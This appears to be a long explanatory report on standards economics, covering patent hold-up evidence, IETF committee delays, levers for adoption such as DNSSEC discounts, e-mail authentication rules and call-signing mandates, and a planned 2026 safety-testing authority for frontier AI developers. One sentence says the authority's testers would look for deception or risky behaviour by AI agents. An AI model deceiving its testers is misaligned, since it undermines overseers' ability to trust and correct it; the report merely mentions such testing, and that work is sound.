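Elhauge (2008), in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?*, disputes the conclusion that royalties are generally too high. He argues that the rates predicted by models of holdup and royalty stacking are often, perhaps usually, below the best level. If he is right, forcing royalties down could reduce the reward for useful inventions.

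Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up*, looked for signs of harm in US prices. They reasoned that hold-up should slow innovation, and so slow the fall in prices after adjusting for inflation and improvements in quality. They compared products that depend on many standard-essential patents with products that do not:

| Product | Average annual price fall, 1997–2013 |
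|---|---|
| Laptops | 31% |
| Televisions | 19% |
| Telephone equipment | 10% |
| Audio equipment | 7% |
| Average of seven patent-reliant products | 14% |
| New cars | Under 3% |

Cars contain many patented parts, but one maker's engine does not have to work with another's. Electronics may improve faster than cars, so Galetovic and colleagues also compared digital products with one another. Prices in the patent-reliant group fell two to four times as fast as prices of digital watches, electronic test equipment and gaming machines.

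In their other test, Galetovic and colleagues used the US Supreme Court's 2006 eBay decision, which made it harder for many patent owners to stop a product's sale. If hold-up had been slowing innovation, prices of patent-reliant products should have fallen faster after the ruling, relative to those of other products. The researchers found no such change.

According to Compass Lexecon (2022), an economics consultancy, critics reply that nobody can observe how fast prices would have fallen without hold-up. Galetovic and Haber (2016) answer that if the hold-up theory were right, falling manufacturing costs could not rescue an industry, because patent owners would raise royalties to take the savings.

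The model of separate owners gives this answer some support. With three owners, a $10 fall in manufacturing costs would lower the buyer's price by only $2.50, since higher royalties would absorb the rest. Prices that fall by 10% to 30% a year are hard to reconcile with stacking that severe, but they are compatible with a milder overcharge. If royalties kept a phone's price 5% higher than it would otherwise be, the price would still fall just as fast.

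The price data also cover only products that succeeded, so they would miss any standard that royalties stopped before anyone built products for it. For a new standard, that is the more worrying possibility. The data are therefore better evidence that royalty stacking did not ruin the electronics industry than that a standards body can ignore stacking.

Research funding is a reason for some caution about the case for hold-up. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP paid for Lemley and Shapiro's research, and most of these companies make products that use others' patents. The Hoover Institution at Stanford supported Galetovic and colleagues.

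### How commercial stakes slow agreement

Settling royalties early gives participants more to argue about while they write the standard. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012), Simcoe measured how much commercial interests slowed the IETF. He used 2,601 draft documents from 249 committees between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming a business.

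Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a committee's mailing list that had company-style addresses, ending in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Committees with more companies might also have handled harder technical problems, so he compared IETF standards with documents the IETF publishes only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same process, but firms have less reason to fight over the informational and experimental documents, which nobody has to follow.

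In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of roughly eight months. The average standard in the data took a little over two years. His other main estimates ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or about four months to a year in total.

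The study does not show that patents caused the delay. Simcoe also counted the related patents that participating organisations held, and in his main comparison this count had no statistically significant effect. The count was a crude measure because few of those patents would have been essential to any particular standard. A firm can also gain from having its design chosen even if it holds no patent on it, for instance because it has already built a product that uses the design.

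Some of the extra time may have been worthwhile, since a longer search can produce a better design. But Simcoe's theory predicts too much delay when the winners cannot easily compensate the losers. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, which he attributes to those authors having less to offer in a compromise.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2011) describes such disputes as a war of attrition, in which the side that can wait longest wins. Farrell and Simcoe find that choosing at random immediately may do better or worse than waiting, depending on how much the delay helps reveal the better design. They also consider letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks.

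### Choices before the text is final

A standards body has the most influence over royalties while it can still choose a different technique. Its options for settling royalties differ in what adopters learn and in which contributors may withhold their ideas.

| Choice | What adopters learn | Contributions the body may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure only | Which patents participants know about | Firms that want to keep their patent plans secret |
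| Require a FRAND promise | That a licence will be available | Firms that want to keep a technique to themselves |
| Require a maximum royalty | The most each participant will charge | Owners who expect to negotiate more later |
| Form a pool first | One price for the members' patents | Owners who expect to earn more outside it |
| Require royalty-free licences | That participants will charge nothing | Research firms and universities that depend on royalties |
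| Avoid known patents | That those patents will not apply | The better technique, if somebody has patented it |

The size of these losses is uncertain and depends on how the contributors make money. A cloud provider that expects to sell storage for signed records might give up royalties on them willingly. A university that invented the linking technique would have no such sales to make up for lost royalties. If it refused to take part, the standard could lose a good design, and the university might still hold a patent that covers the design the others chose instead.

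The body could instead buy out an owner with a fixed payment. In the first example, nine separate owners earned $900 in total and only ten firms adopted. If a sponsor paid the owners slightly more than $900 to waive their royalties, they would be better off and all 100 firms could adopt. The firms' combined gain would rise from $50 to $5,000. The owners would ask for more if they knew about that gain, which is a good reason to make the offer while another technique is still available.

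If nobody will fund a buyout, maximum royalties are a compromise, but the standards body should add them up before it approves the text. Nine separate caps of $10 would allow a total of $90, leaving adopters no better off than in the stacking model. A cap on the total would prevent this, but the patent owners would have to agree how to divide it, and Simcoe's results suggest that such bargaining could take months.

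Patent owners who stay outside the process remain a risk under every option, and under the open-source licences that some AI agent protocols use. The body can search for outsiders' patents and approach the owners before it publishes the standard, but it will miss some patents, and some owners will refuse to name a price. A second linking technique in the specification, which developers could switch to without rebuilding their systems, would limit what these owners could charge. It would also add complexity, which discourages firms from adopting a standard, so it is worth including only when the first technique carries a serious patent risk.

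## Choosing a lever when adoption stalls

When a standard stalls because firms are reluctant to adopt it, an outsider can often get them to do so. A sponsor can pay firms to adopt it, a gatekeeper can refuse to deal with firms that don't, a government can refuse to buy from them, and a legislature can penalise them. These levers are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones can move firms that no payment would persuade, but fewer people can use them, and mistakes are harder to undo.

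### Subsidy: discounts for signed domain names

DNSSEC, the system of signatures for the internet's directory of names, involves two separate jobs, signing and checking, and protects users only if both are done. The registrar, the company that sold the domain name, usually does the signing. It signs the name's directory entries with a key and sends a fingerprint of the key to the registry, which manages all names with the same ending, such as .nl. The visitor's internet provider usually does the checking. Its servers compare the signature with the published fingerprint and withhold the answer if the two do not match.

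Several European registries encouraged signing by charging registrars less for signed names. Sweden's registry began with a 2.5% discount, which had almost no effect. It then offered 5% on any name signed by the end of the year, and the number of signed names jumped from 4,000 to 172,000 overnight, according to CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012). The deadline may have mattered as much as the larger discount.

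The Dutch discount was €0.28 on a yearly fee of €3.40. Bakker (2018), in *Policy instruments and the adoption of DNSSEC*, interviewed the Dutch registry, SIDN, and a few internet companies, which put a hosting company's one-off cost of signing at €3,000 to €7,000. A company could recover that in five years with between about 2,100 and 5,000 signed names. If it also bought an optional €50,000 device for storing keys, it would need around 40,000. The discount therefore did little for small companies, which the figures for July 2017 confirm:

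| Ending | Discount for signing | Share of names signed | Large operators | Small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .nl (Netherlands) | Yes | 52% | 63% | 9% |
| .se (Sweden) | Yes | 51% | 63% | 5% |
| .com | No | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| .net | No | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| .org | No | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The figures come from van Rijswijk-Deij's *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (2018). They alone don't prove that the discounts caused the difference, because the same registries also trained registrars and supported free software. Better evidence comes from two registrars that sold names under several endings, Loopia in Sweden and KPN in the Netherlands. APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017) reports that both signed names under every ending but sent the fingerprint to the registry only where they earned a discount. Under the other endings they had done most of the work, but nobody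 could check the signatures without the fingerprint.

To offer a subsidy like this, a sponsor needs a steady income and only a small number of firms to persuade. SIDN spent several million euros on its programme between 2012 and 2017. Fourteen operators accounted for over 80% of signed .nl names, and three for over 80% of signed .se names. The operators' customers did not have to do anything, as the Internet Society (2014) noted when .nl reached two million signed names.

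### What the discounts did not buy

Firms did what the discount required and often little more. US government guidelines recommended replacing a common type of signing key every 90 days, because attackers could eventually break a key that short. Among signed .nl names, large operators followed this advice for 8% and small operators for 39%. In Sweden the figures were 6% and 43%. Most of the names that fell short kept the same key throughout the study, which covered more than a year. The discount did not require firms to replace keys, which is complicated and risks making the site unreachable.

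SIDN later paid only for domain names signed with secure, modern algorithms, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*. That rule is easy to enforce because anyone can see which algorithm a name uses. Similarly, a sponsor of the signed record of agent actions could pay a hotel only if its system rejected a forged record in a test, not just for installing the software.

The discounts also paid only for signing names, not for checking the signatures. In late 2017 about 49% of .nl names were signed, but Dutch access providers checked only 22% of look-ups. If traffic had been spread evenly over all names, about 11% of look-ups would have been fully protected. The checking rates in Norway and Sweden were 78% and 74%.

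Bakker's interviewees estimated that checking would cost a large access provider €200,000 to €300,000. The estimate came from SIDN and a smaller provider because the two largest Dutch providers, KPN and Ziggo, declined to take part. Even with only a million customers, a large provider would pay at most 30 cents per customer, so cost alone probably did not stop the large providers.

Other people's mistakes were a greater risk to them. If a website's owner made an error in signing, customers of providers that checked signatures couldn't reach the site, while it worked normally for everyone else. Those customers blamed their provider. One small Dutch provider, BIT, initially received three calls a day about such failures, and SIDN put the cost of a support call at around €50. When a large US provider began checking, errors at nasa.gov made that site unreachable for its customers at a time of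 great public interest in NASA. APNIC's *Network protocols and their use* (2019) says the provider had to choose between turning off checking and keeping a list of exceptions by hand.

SIDN responded by monitoring signed names and telling registrars about errors, and BIT's calls fell to about one a month. KPN began checking signatures in 2020. By December 2022, around 60% of Dutch internet users had a provider or other service that checked them, although VodafoneZiggo still did not, according to SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*. A sponsor that wanted faster progress could have offered to cover providers' support costs during the first year, when the risk was greatest.

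Worldwide, by contrast, checking is more common than signing. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that 36% of look-ups were checked in 2025 but only 7% of names were signed. Signing often still involves several manual steps at different companies, and a small discount is poor compensation for the risk of taking a site offline. Some national registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, now collect key changes automatically. The registry for .com, which accounts for 42% of all domain names, cannot do this without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names.

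### When a temporary subsidy is enough

A sponsor would like to stop paying at some point. Weber (2016), in *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization*, models when that is possible. In the model, a firm adopts if

*A* + *e* × *x* > *c* − *u*

Here *A* is the value the firm would get from the standard if no other firm adopted it, and it varies between firms. The share of firms that have adopted is *x*, the extra value at full adoption is *e*, the cost is *c* and the subsidy is *u*. Adoption grows whenever more firms meet this condition than have already adopted.

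Suppose *A* ranges evenly from 0 to $40 a year, *c* is $50 and *e* is $60. These numbers are invented. Without a subsidy nobody starts. If half the firms had somehow adopted, the network would be worth $30 to each, and exactly half of them would find the standard worthwhile. That is the critical mass:

| Share that has adopted | Share that would want to, without a subsidy | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
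| 0% | 0% | Nobody starts |
| 40% | 35% | Adoption shrinks |
| 50% | 50% | It could go either way |
| 60% | 65% | Adoption grows |

A subsidy of $12 would bring in the first 5% of firms, and their presence would attract more. The sponsor could stop once adoption had safely passed 50%, but if the sponsor ran out of money at 40%, adoption would fall back to zero. A larger subsidy costs more per firm but may not have to last as long, so the fastest plan is sometimes the cheapest. Without the network benefit, the same $12 would attract only 5% of firms, and they would leave when the subsidy ended.

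DNSSEC does not seem to have reached critical mass even in the Netherlands. SIDN reported in December 2022 that close to 60% of .nl names were signed, but that the share had risen by only one or two percentage points a year for four years, while the discount was still available.

A temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect without a network benefit if the standard is cheap to keep running, though it won't bring in firms that were never paid. Norway's registry gave a 10% discount for two years, plus a final bonus in December 2017, and the share of signed domains held steady afterwards, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*. Weber's argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that firms pay a continuing charge and can leave at any time. Most of the cost of signing comes at the start, so Norwegian registrars had little reason to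 undo work they had already finished.

SIDN has since begun to reduce its discount for signing. Registrars must now have signed a minimum share of their .nl names to earn any of its other discounts, such as those for e-mail security. This costs SIDN less and keeps some pressure on registrars to sign, but it works only on firms that want the other discounts.

### Gatekeeper requirement: Google, Yahoo and forged e-mail

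In e-mail, the cost of adopting standards falls on the wrong parties. Three standards help a mail service detect a forged sender. SPF lists the computers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the address the reader sees. Under DMARC's mildest policy, "none", the domain's owner can monitor messages that fail but does not ask mail services to quarantine or reject them.

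With e-mail anti-spoofing standards, the sender does the work, but most of the benefit goes to whoever receives the mail. In 2015 only 1% of the million most popular websites' domains had a DMARC policy. To find out why, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) contacted 4,000 e-mail administrators for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*. Nine replied, so the answers are only suggestive. Two said that nobody penalised a domain for publishing no records. One cared whether people writing to his customers had set up SPF, but had no such motive to set it up himself. Of the eight respondents' systems that the researchers could examine, seven checked incoming mail against SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records.

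SIDN also tried a subsidy for DMARC, a discount of 16 cents a year for each .nl name that had it (Wullink 2019, *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards*). But a subsidy has to reach each sender or its registrar, while a large mail service can pressure senders everywhere by threatening not to deliver their messages.

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo together announced rules for bulk senders that took effect from February 2024. Anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses had to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. Google first delayed some of the messages that broke the rules and later began rejecting them, which gave senders time to find their mistakes. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in 2025.

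Google said that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024. EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC services, found policies on about 27% of 1.8 million leading domains in 2023 and 48% in 2025. But a policy of "none" was enough to satisfy the mail services' rules, and only about 8% of the domains in 2025 had a policy that forged messages should be rejected, so counting policies would greatly overstate how many domains were protected. Some owners start with "none" to find legitimate mail that would fail, then move to a stricter policy. Others may stay at "none" because the rules require nothing more.

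When the firms that pay to adopt a standard are not the ones that benefit, a gatekeeper's requirement works best if the gatekeeper benefits. A mail service that will have fewer forgeries to filter, for example, has a reason to enforce the rule without being paid. The gatekeeper also has to be large enough that firms cannot do without it. The card networks' liability shift and the browsers' warnings about unencrypted sites worked in a similar way.

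The weakness of relying on a gatekeeper is that it decides what to require and whom to exempt. It may set weak requirements to avoid losing wanted mail, or design the rule to suit its own products. If a hotel-booking platform required signed records from every agent, it could also favour agents from its own parent company. Firms that wanted the requirement would have to persuade the platform, because they could not vote to replace it.

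### Public procurement: comply or explain

A government can use its own purchases to create demand for a standard without regulating private firms. The Dutch government keeps a list of open standards, including DNSSEC, that public bodies must use unless they give a very good reason not to. A public body that wants a new website has to ask its supplier for a domain name signed with DNSSEC, so the supplier is paid for work that private buyers rarely request.

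Bakker reports that the share of public and semi-public bodies' domain names that were signed rose from 11% in 2014 to 59% in 2017. Among municipalities, it rose from nearly zero to 63%. Over roughly the same period, the share for all .nl names rose from 36% to 49%. The discount for registrars was available throughout, and public bodies had lagged well behind other owners despite it before 2014. The list and ministers' attention to it therefore probably had an effect separate from the discount's.

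Adoption was lower in sectors the policy did not cover. In 2017 SIDN found that only 6% of banks' domain names and 22% of internet providers' domain names were signed. Banks and internet providers differ from municipalities in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the change over time.

Even so, about two-fifths of the public bodies' domain names were still unsigned several years after signing became an official requirement. The responsible minister told parliament that progress was too slow, and the government prepared a law to make the policy mandatory. Allowing bodies to explain why they haven't complied puts little pressure on them if nobody reads the explanations. One ministry was stricter with the domains it registered for central government, keeping e-mail switched off until a new domain met all the relevant standards.

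Procurement also depends on how much suppliers value the government's business. SIDN's *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE* reports that customers had been asking Microsoft for years to support DNSSEC in its cloud services, but that Microsoft had no short-term plans to do so. A Dutch municipality whose whole office ran on Microsoft's software could hardly threaten to leave. Microsoft later added DNSSEC to its hosted e-mail. Still, a single mid-sized government is a small customer to a global supplier, and several governments with the same requirement would have more influence.

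Bakker points out that the policy also had a gap, since it dealt with signing but neglected checking. The government could have required its own access providers to check signatures, which would have given KPN and Ziggo a commercial reason to build the service.

### Legal mandate: signing telephone calls

A mandate can reach firms that would never adopt a standard in return for money or at a customer's request, so it is the natural response to free-riding. But legislators have to know which firms can comply and what those firms should be able to do afterwards. For example, *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) reports that Denmark required registrars of .dk names to support DNSSEC by January 2021. Registrars had to offer signing, but domain owners could decline it. About 2% of .dk names were signed in 2018, and SIDN listed Denmark among the notable climbers in 2022.

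The United States mandated a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to combat callers who fake their telephone numbers. The caller's phone company signs a statement about the number, including how confident it is that the caller may use it. The receiving company checks the signature and can warn its customer or block the call. The signing company pays for the system, but most of the people who receive fewer fraudulent calls are other companies' customers.

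The TRACED Act of 2019 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, to mandate the standards on networks that use internet technology. Large carriers had until 30 June 2021. The FCC gave carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer up to two more years because they had less money and staff for the work. Each carrier needs authorisation from the scheme's administrator, a certificate, and software or an outside service to sign calls. Much of this cost does not depend on the number of calls, so small carriers pay more per line. The Act also barred carriers from adding a separate charge for the service to consumers' bills.

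Some small carriers had relied on a larger company to sign their calls with that company's certificate. Since September 2025 the FCC has required them to use their own certificates, even if another company does the technical work. This makes it easier to trace a bad call to the carrier responsible, but it also removes one way of sharing the cost.

The larger problem is that older telephone equipment cannot carry the signature. As with BGPsec, every link on the path must support the signature, so a call between two modern networks can lose it at an older link in between. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, reported that roughly 40% of calls arrived signed in 2024 and 2025, several years after the main deadline. Its figures come from carriers that use its products, so they may not represent the whole country.

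Congress had exempted the older networks because the standards did not work on them. The exemption was reasonable, but it gave carriers a reason to keep old equipment and reduced the benefit to those that had replaced it. In 2025 the FCC proposed rules for authenticating calls on older networks. A valid signature also does not show that the caller is honest, and some automated fraud calls have one.

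Mandates can also harm quality. In 2008 the US government ordered DNSSEC signing for .gov names, and the work produced a significant number of errors, according to SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors*. The errors affected users whose providers checked signatures, so the badly executed mandate discouraged providers from checking. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) found DNSSEC on less than 10% of the .gov names used by the US emergency-alert bodies it studied. But the order was aimed at federal agencies and many of these bodies are local, so the figure is a poor measure of compliance.

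### An abandoned mandate: radios in cars

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio lets cars broadcast their position and speed so that each can warn its driver of a collision. A car's radio is useful only when it meets another car that has one. If 30% of cars had radios, both cars would have one in only 9% of random encounters. If about 6% of the fleet is replaced each year, a law that covered only new cars would take five years to put radios in 30% of cars.

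This is a coordination problem in which the early adopters, car buyers, would have to pay for years before they saw much benefit. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded that the market was unlikely to solve it. In January 2017 it proposed requiring a radio in every new light vehicle, at an estimated $135 to $301 per vehicle. It expected total benefits to overtake costs only between 2029 and 2032. The rule would have let manufacturers decide which safety warnings to build on the radio.

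The agency never finished the rule. A rival technology based on mobile-phone networks gained support, and some in the industry argued that the proposed radio standard was already outdated. Toyota had announced that it would start fitting the radios in 2021, but it paused the plan in 2019, citing a lack of commitment from other manufacturers and uncertainty about the radio frequencies. In 2020 the FCC gave more than half of the frequencies reserved for the system to Wi-Fi and assigned the rest to the rival technology. The road-safety agency withdrew its proposal in November 2023.

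A proposed mandate can thus leave a firm that acts on it early worse off than if there had been no proposal. Manufacturers that waited lost little, but any that had installed the original radios had paid for equipment with few other radios to communicate with and no lasting right to the frequencies it used. The plan was especially fragile because its benefits were slow to appear, so it had to survive changes of government, technology and frequency policy before drivers had any reason to defend it. A subsidy for lorry fleets or city buses, which meet one another often, would have tested the idea sooner and more cheaply.

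### Matching the lever to the obstacle

The choice of lever depends mainly on why firms have refused so far:

| Obstacle | What firms are likely to say | Lever to try first | Who must be willing | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | "We would join if enough others did" | A temporary subsidy, or public procurement to supply the first customers | A sponsor or government that can pay until critical mass | The money or patience runs out too early |
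| Free-riding | "We benefit whether or not we join" | A gatekeeper requirement, or a mandate if no gatekeeper reaches every firm | A large gatekeeper, or a legislature and a regulator | Firms do the minimum, or exemptions leave gaps |
| Misplaced cost | "We would pay and somebody else would gain" | A payment from whoever gains, or a requirement if the gatekeeper is the one that gains | The party that benefits | The payment rewards installation instead of use |
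| Disputed fees | "We would join on other terms" | Changing the fee or contract before using any other lever | Whoever sets the terms | A requirement forces firms to pay a fee they still consider unfair |

Firms often face more than one of these obstacles. Hotels that decline to check signed records may object both to the cost and to how few agents carry them. The developer could address the cost by paying the first few hundred hotels to start checking, but it would also have to sign its own agents' actions from the same date. If hotels still refused after most agents carried records, a booking platform could list only hotels that check them.

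A mandate makes most sense after experience with a weaker lever has shown that the standard works and which firms can't comply. When waiting would allow serious harm, legislators may reasonably act sooner. They can limit the damage from a poor choice by requiring a result, such as rejecting forged records, and letting firms decide which technology to use. That approach is harder when the firms' systems must work together, because somebody has to choose a common format.

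## A shared safety standards body for AI developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most powerful AI models before their release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the proposal came then because the US government had shut down Fable 5, an Anthropic model, almost overnight about a month earlier, and developers wanted a more predictable process.

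Under Hassabis's plan, frontier developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception or risky behaviour by agents. If the tests proved reliable, models could soon have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and open-source software. The rules would cover frontier-class models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

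Hassabis wrote that the funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would pay for world-class technical staff and the computing needed for large-scale testing.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had begun talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Later that month, its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

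The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). These details come from unnamed people, and the authority's name is tentative. One news aggregator has since reported a formal launch in October, but without confirmation from one of the companies or a major news outlet, it is safer to treat the authority as a plan.

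### Common formats and costly promises

The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Some of this work is a coordination problem, which means a developer would still want to take part once all its rivals had. The rest invites free-riding, because a developer could leave the work to its rivals.

| Task | Would a developer take part if its rivals did? | Main problem |
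|---|---|---|
| Using common test methods | Yes, because customers could compare results | Coordination |
| Using a common format for incidents | Yes, because it could learn from others' reports | Coordination |
| Reporting its own incidents | Perhaps not, because rivals learn while it takes the blame | Free-riding |
| Accepting the same certified auditors | Yes, because one certificate would satisfy many customers | Coordination |
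| Paying for shared testing | Perhaps not, if it could use the methods for free | Free-riding |
| Delaying a release for tests | Often not, because it could win customers while rivals waited | Free-riding |

The founders could make progress on common methods and formats without any power to punish. They would still argue over whose methods to use, because each has its own tests and would rather the others change theirs. They would find it much harder to agree on delays than on common methods.

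Suppose two developers each have a model ready and must decide whether to wait 30 days for testing. In this invented example, each loses $20 million in postponed sales if both wait. If only one waits, customers switch to its rival, so it loses $100 million and the rival gains $80 million. When a developer waits, it also reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and that reduction is worth $30 million to each developer.

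| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 40 | −70 |
| Developer releases | 110 | 0 |

Both developers would do better if both waited than if both released untested models. But each gains 70 more by releasing, whatever its rival does, so a rival's promise to wait doesn't give it a reason to wait. Waiting would become the better choice only if customers, insurers or a government reduced the gain from releasing an untested model by more than 70.

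Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* mentions a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That wording suggests the labs might slow down if their rivals did.

This could be true if a single careless release were enough to cause the accident. The safety benefit would then arrive only if both developers waited. A developer that valued that benefit at more than 100 would wait if it could trust its rival to wait, which would make delay a coordination problem after all. An authority that could verify who was waiting would help even if it could not impose penalties. But in an industry with many developers, one that cared less about accidents could spoil the arrangement for all the others.

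Delaying a model's release also does not prevent harm it causes before then. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. The authority would need to cover training and internal use as well, which would require more access to companies' systems and probably cost more.

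### What FINRA has that the authority lacks

Hassabis and the founders took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Its power comes from federal law, although it looks like self-regulation. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally belong to it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

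| | FINRA | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary |
| Who pays | Thousands of member firms | Three founders and whoever joins them |
| Government oversight | The SEC | None, under the September plan |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not yet announced |
| Antitrust protection | Considerable, for conduct the SEC supervises | No special protection |

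FINRA bases its fees partly on each firm's revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume, and its income exceeds $1 billion a year. A broker cannot avoid the fees without giving up most of its business, but an AI developer that disliked its fees could leave the authority.

Congress passed the law behind FINRA's predecessor in 1938 but did not make membership compulsory until 1983. Until then, firms could legally stay out, though most that wanted to compete had to join because the law let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another.

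AI companies could try something similar. Google, for instance, rents out computing power as well as developing models, so it could refuse to host models that had not passed the authority's tests. But if several competitors agreed to do this together, they would risk a lawsuit for organising a boycott, because no statute permits them to do so, as one does for the brokers.

Even FINRA relies on the SEC to use its strongest penalty, expulsion. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling one firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI authority with no government supervisor could expel a member, but the member could keep selling its models.

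### Paying for the tests

The budgets of public institutes give a rough idea of what testing costs. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million in initial funding to the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent. Both sums covered research as well as testing, so neither is the price of examining one model, but they show how widely "substantial" funding can vary.

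The industry already pays for one shared body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to TechCentral, Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was the only major frontier developer outside it in July 2026. Members' fees support the Forum, but unlike ARIN it does not appear to publish a fee schedule. It also helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, partly with philanthropists' money. The Forum publishes guidance and helps members share information about threats. It does not approve models for release, so its budget would be a poor guide to the authority's.

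A hypothetical budget shows which developers the cost would burden most. Suppose the authority employs 150 people at $600,000 each, including overheads, and spends $10 million a year on secure systems. It tests 15 models a year, at a computing cost of $4 million each. The total is $160 million a year, including $100 million in fixed costs. Five large developers, with revenue of $50 billion each, submit two models each, and five small ones, with revenue of $50 million each, submit one each.

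| Way to charge | Each large developer | Each small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the total per model | $21.3 million (0.04% of revenue) | $10.7 million (21%) |
| Computing cost only | $8 million (0.02%) | $4 million (8%) |
| Share of the total by revenue | $32 million (0.06%) | $32,000 (0.06%) |

If fees covered only computing, a sponsor would have to pay the other $100 million, and the fees would still deter the small developers. Basing fees on revenue would remove nearly all of the small developers' fee and add $10.7 million to each large developer's.

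Small developers would still have their own costs, because they would have to prepare the model, answer the testers' questions and fix any problems the tests found. If that took $3 million of staff time per model, it would use up 6% of a small developer's revenue even if the test were free. The authority could lend engineers or offer standard software for running the tests, but the large members would have to pay more.

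Like the registry for the signed record, an authority that based its fees on members' revenue would depend on a few large members, which are also the companies it would test most often. A developer unhappy with a result could threaten to leave unless it got a second opinion or a weaker test. To prevent this, founders could commit several years of funding in advance and give up the right to withdraw it.

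For the largest companies, delay will probably matter more than any of these fees. In the earlier example, a developer lost 100, about three times its yearly dues, by waiting while a rival released, so waiving the dues would not persuade it to wait.

### Five positions on who should decide

The founders can reasonably argue that nobody else is ready to do the work. They know how frontier models fail, they have the computing power to test them, and they can begin before a legislature agrees on rules. Formal international standards take too long for developers that release several models a year. A voluntary trial could also show which tests are worth making compulsory, as Hassabis suggested. He told Axios that developers would want to take part because being tested would be prestigious.

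Shared tests could also protect the founders from another sudden government shutdown, and customers might come to see membership as a reason to buy from them. These benefits give the founders a reason to prefer tests they can pass easily, although the benefits themselves don't make the tests worse.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, objects to that. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he contests who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect, though he said he did not dispute the need for guardrails.

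The danger he describes is realistic. A test that awarded points for watching how customers use a model and cutting off suspicious accounts would favor companies that run their models on their own servers. Companies whose customers run the models themselves mostly cannot do these things, even if their models are no more dangerous.

Something similar happened in 1980, when steel producers packed a meeting on electrical wiring standards with people they had recruited to vote against plastic conduit, a competing product. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. An independent majority on the authority's board would make this kind of capture harder, provided the founders did not choose all the independent members. Cohere has an interest in opposing rules that favour the founders, because it competes with them, but that does not weaken its objection.

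Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are most at risk from fixed costs. Many of them give the model away, so they have little revenue to pay for tests. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups may not help, because his rules would apply to any frontier-class model and it is unclear whether a start-up that trained one would be exempt. A developer could also lose the exemption just as it became able to compete with the founders.

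Open models also pose a technical problem, because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. If testers judge an open model without its safeguards, it may fail where a closed model with the same underlying abilities passes. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. On this view, more people can study an open model's weaknesses and build defences against them.

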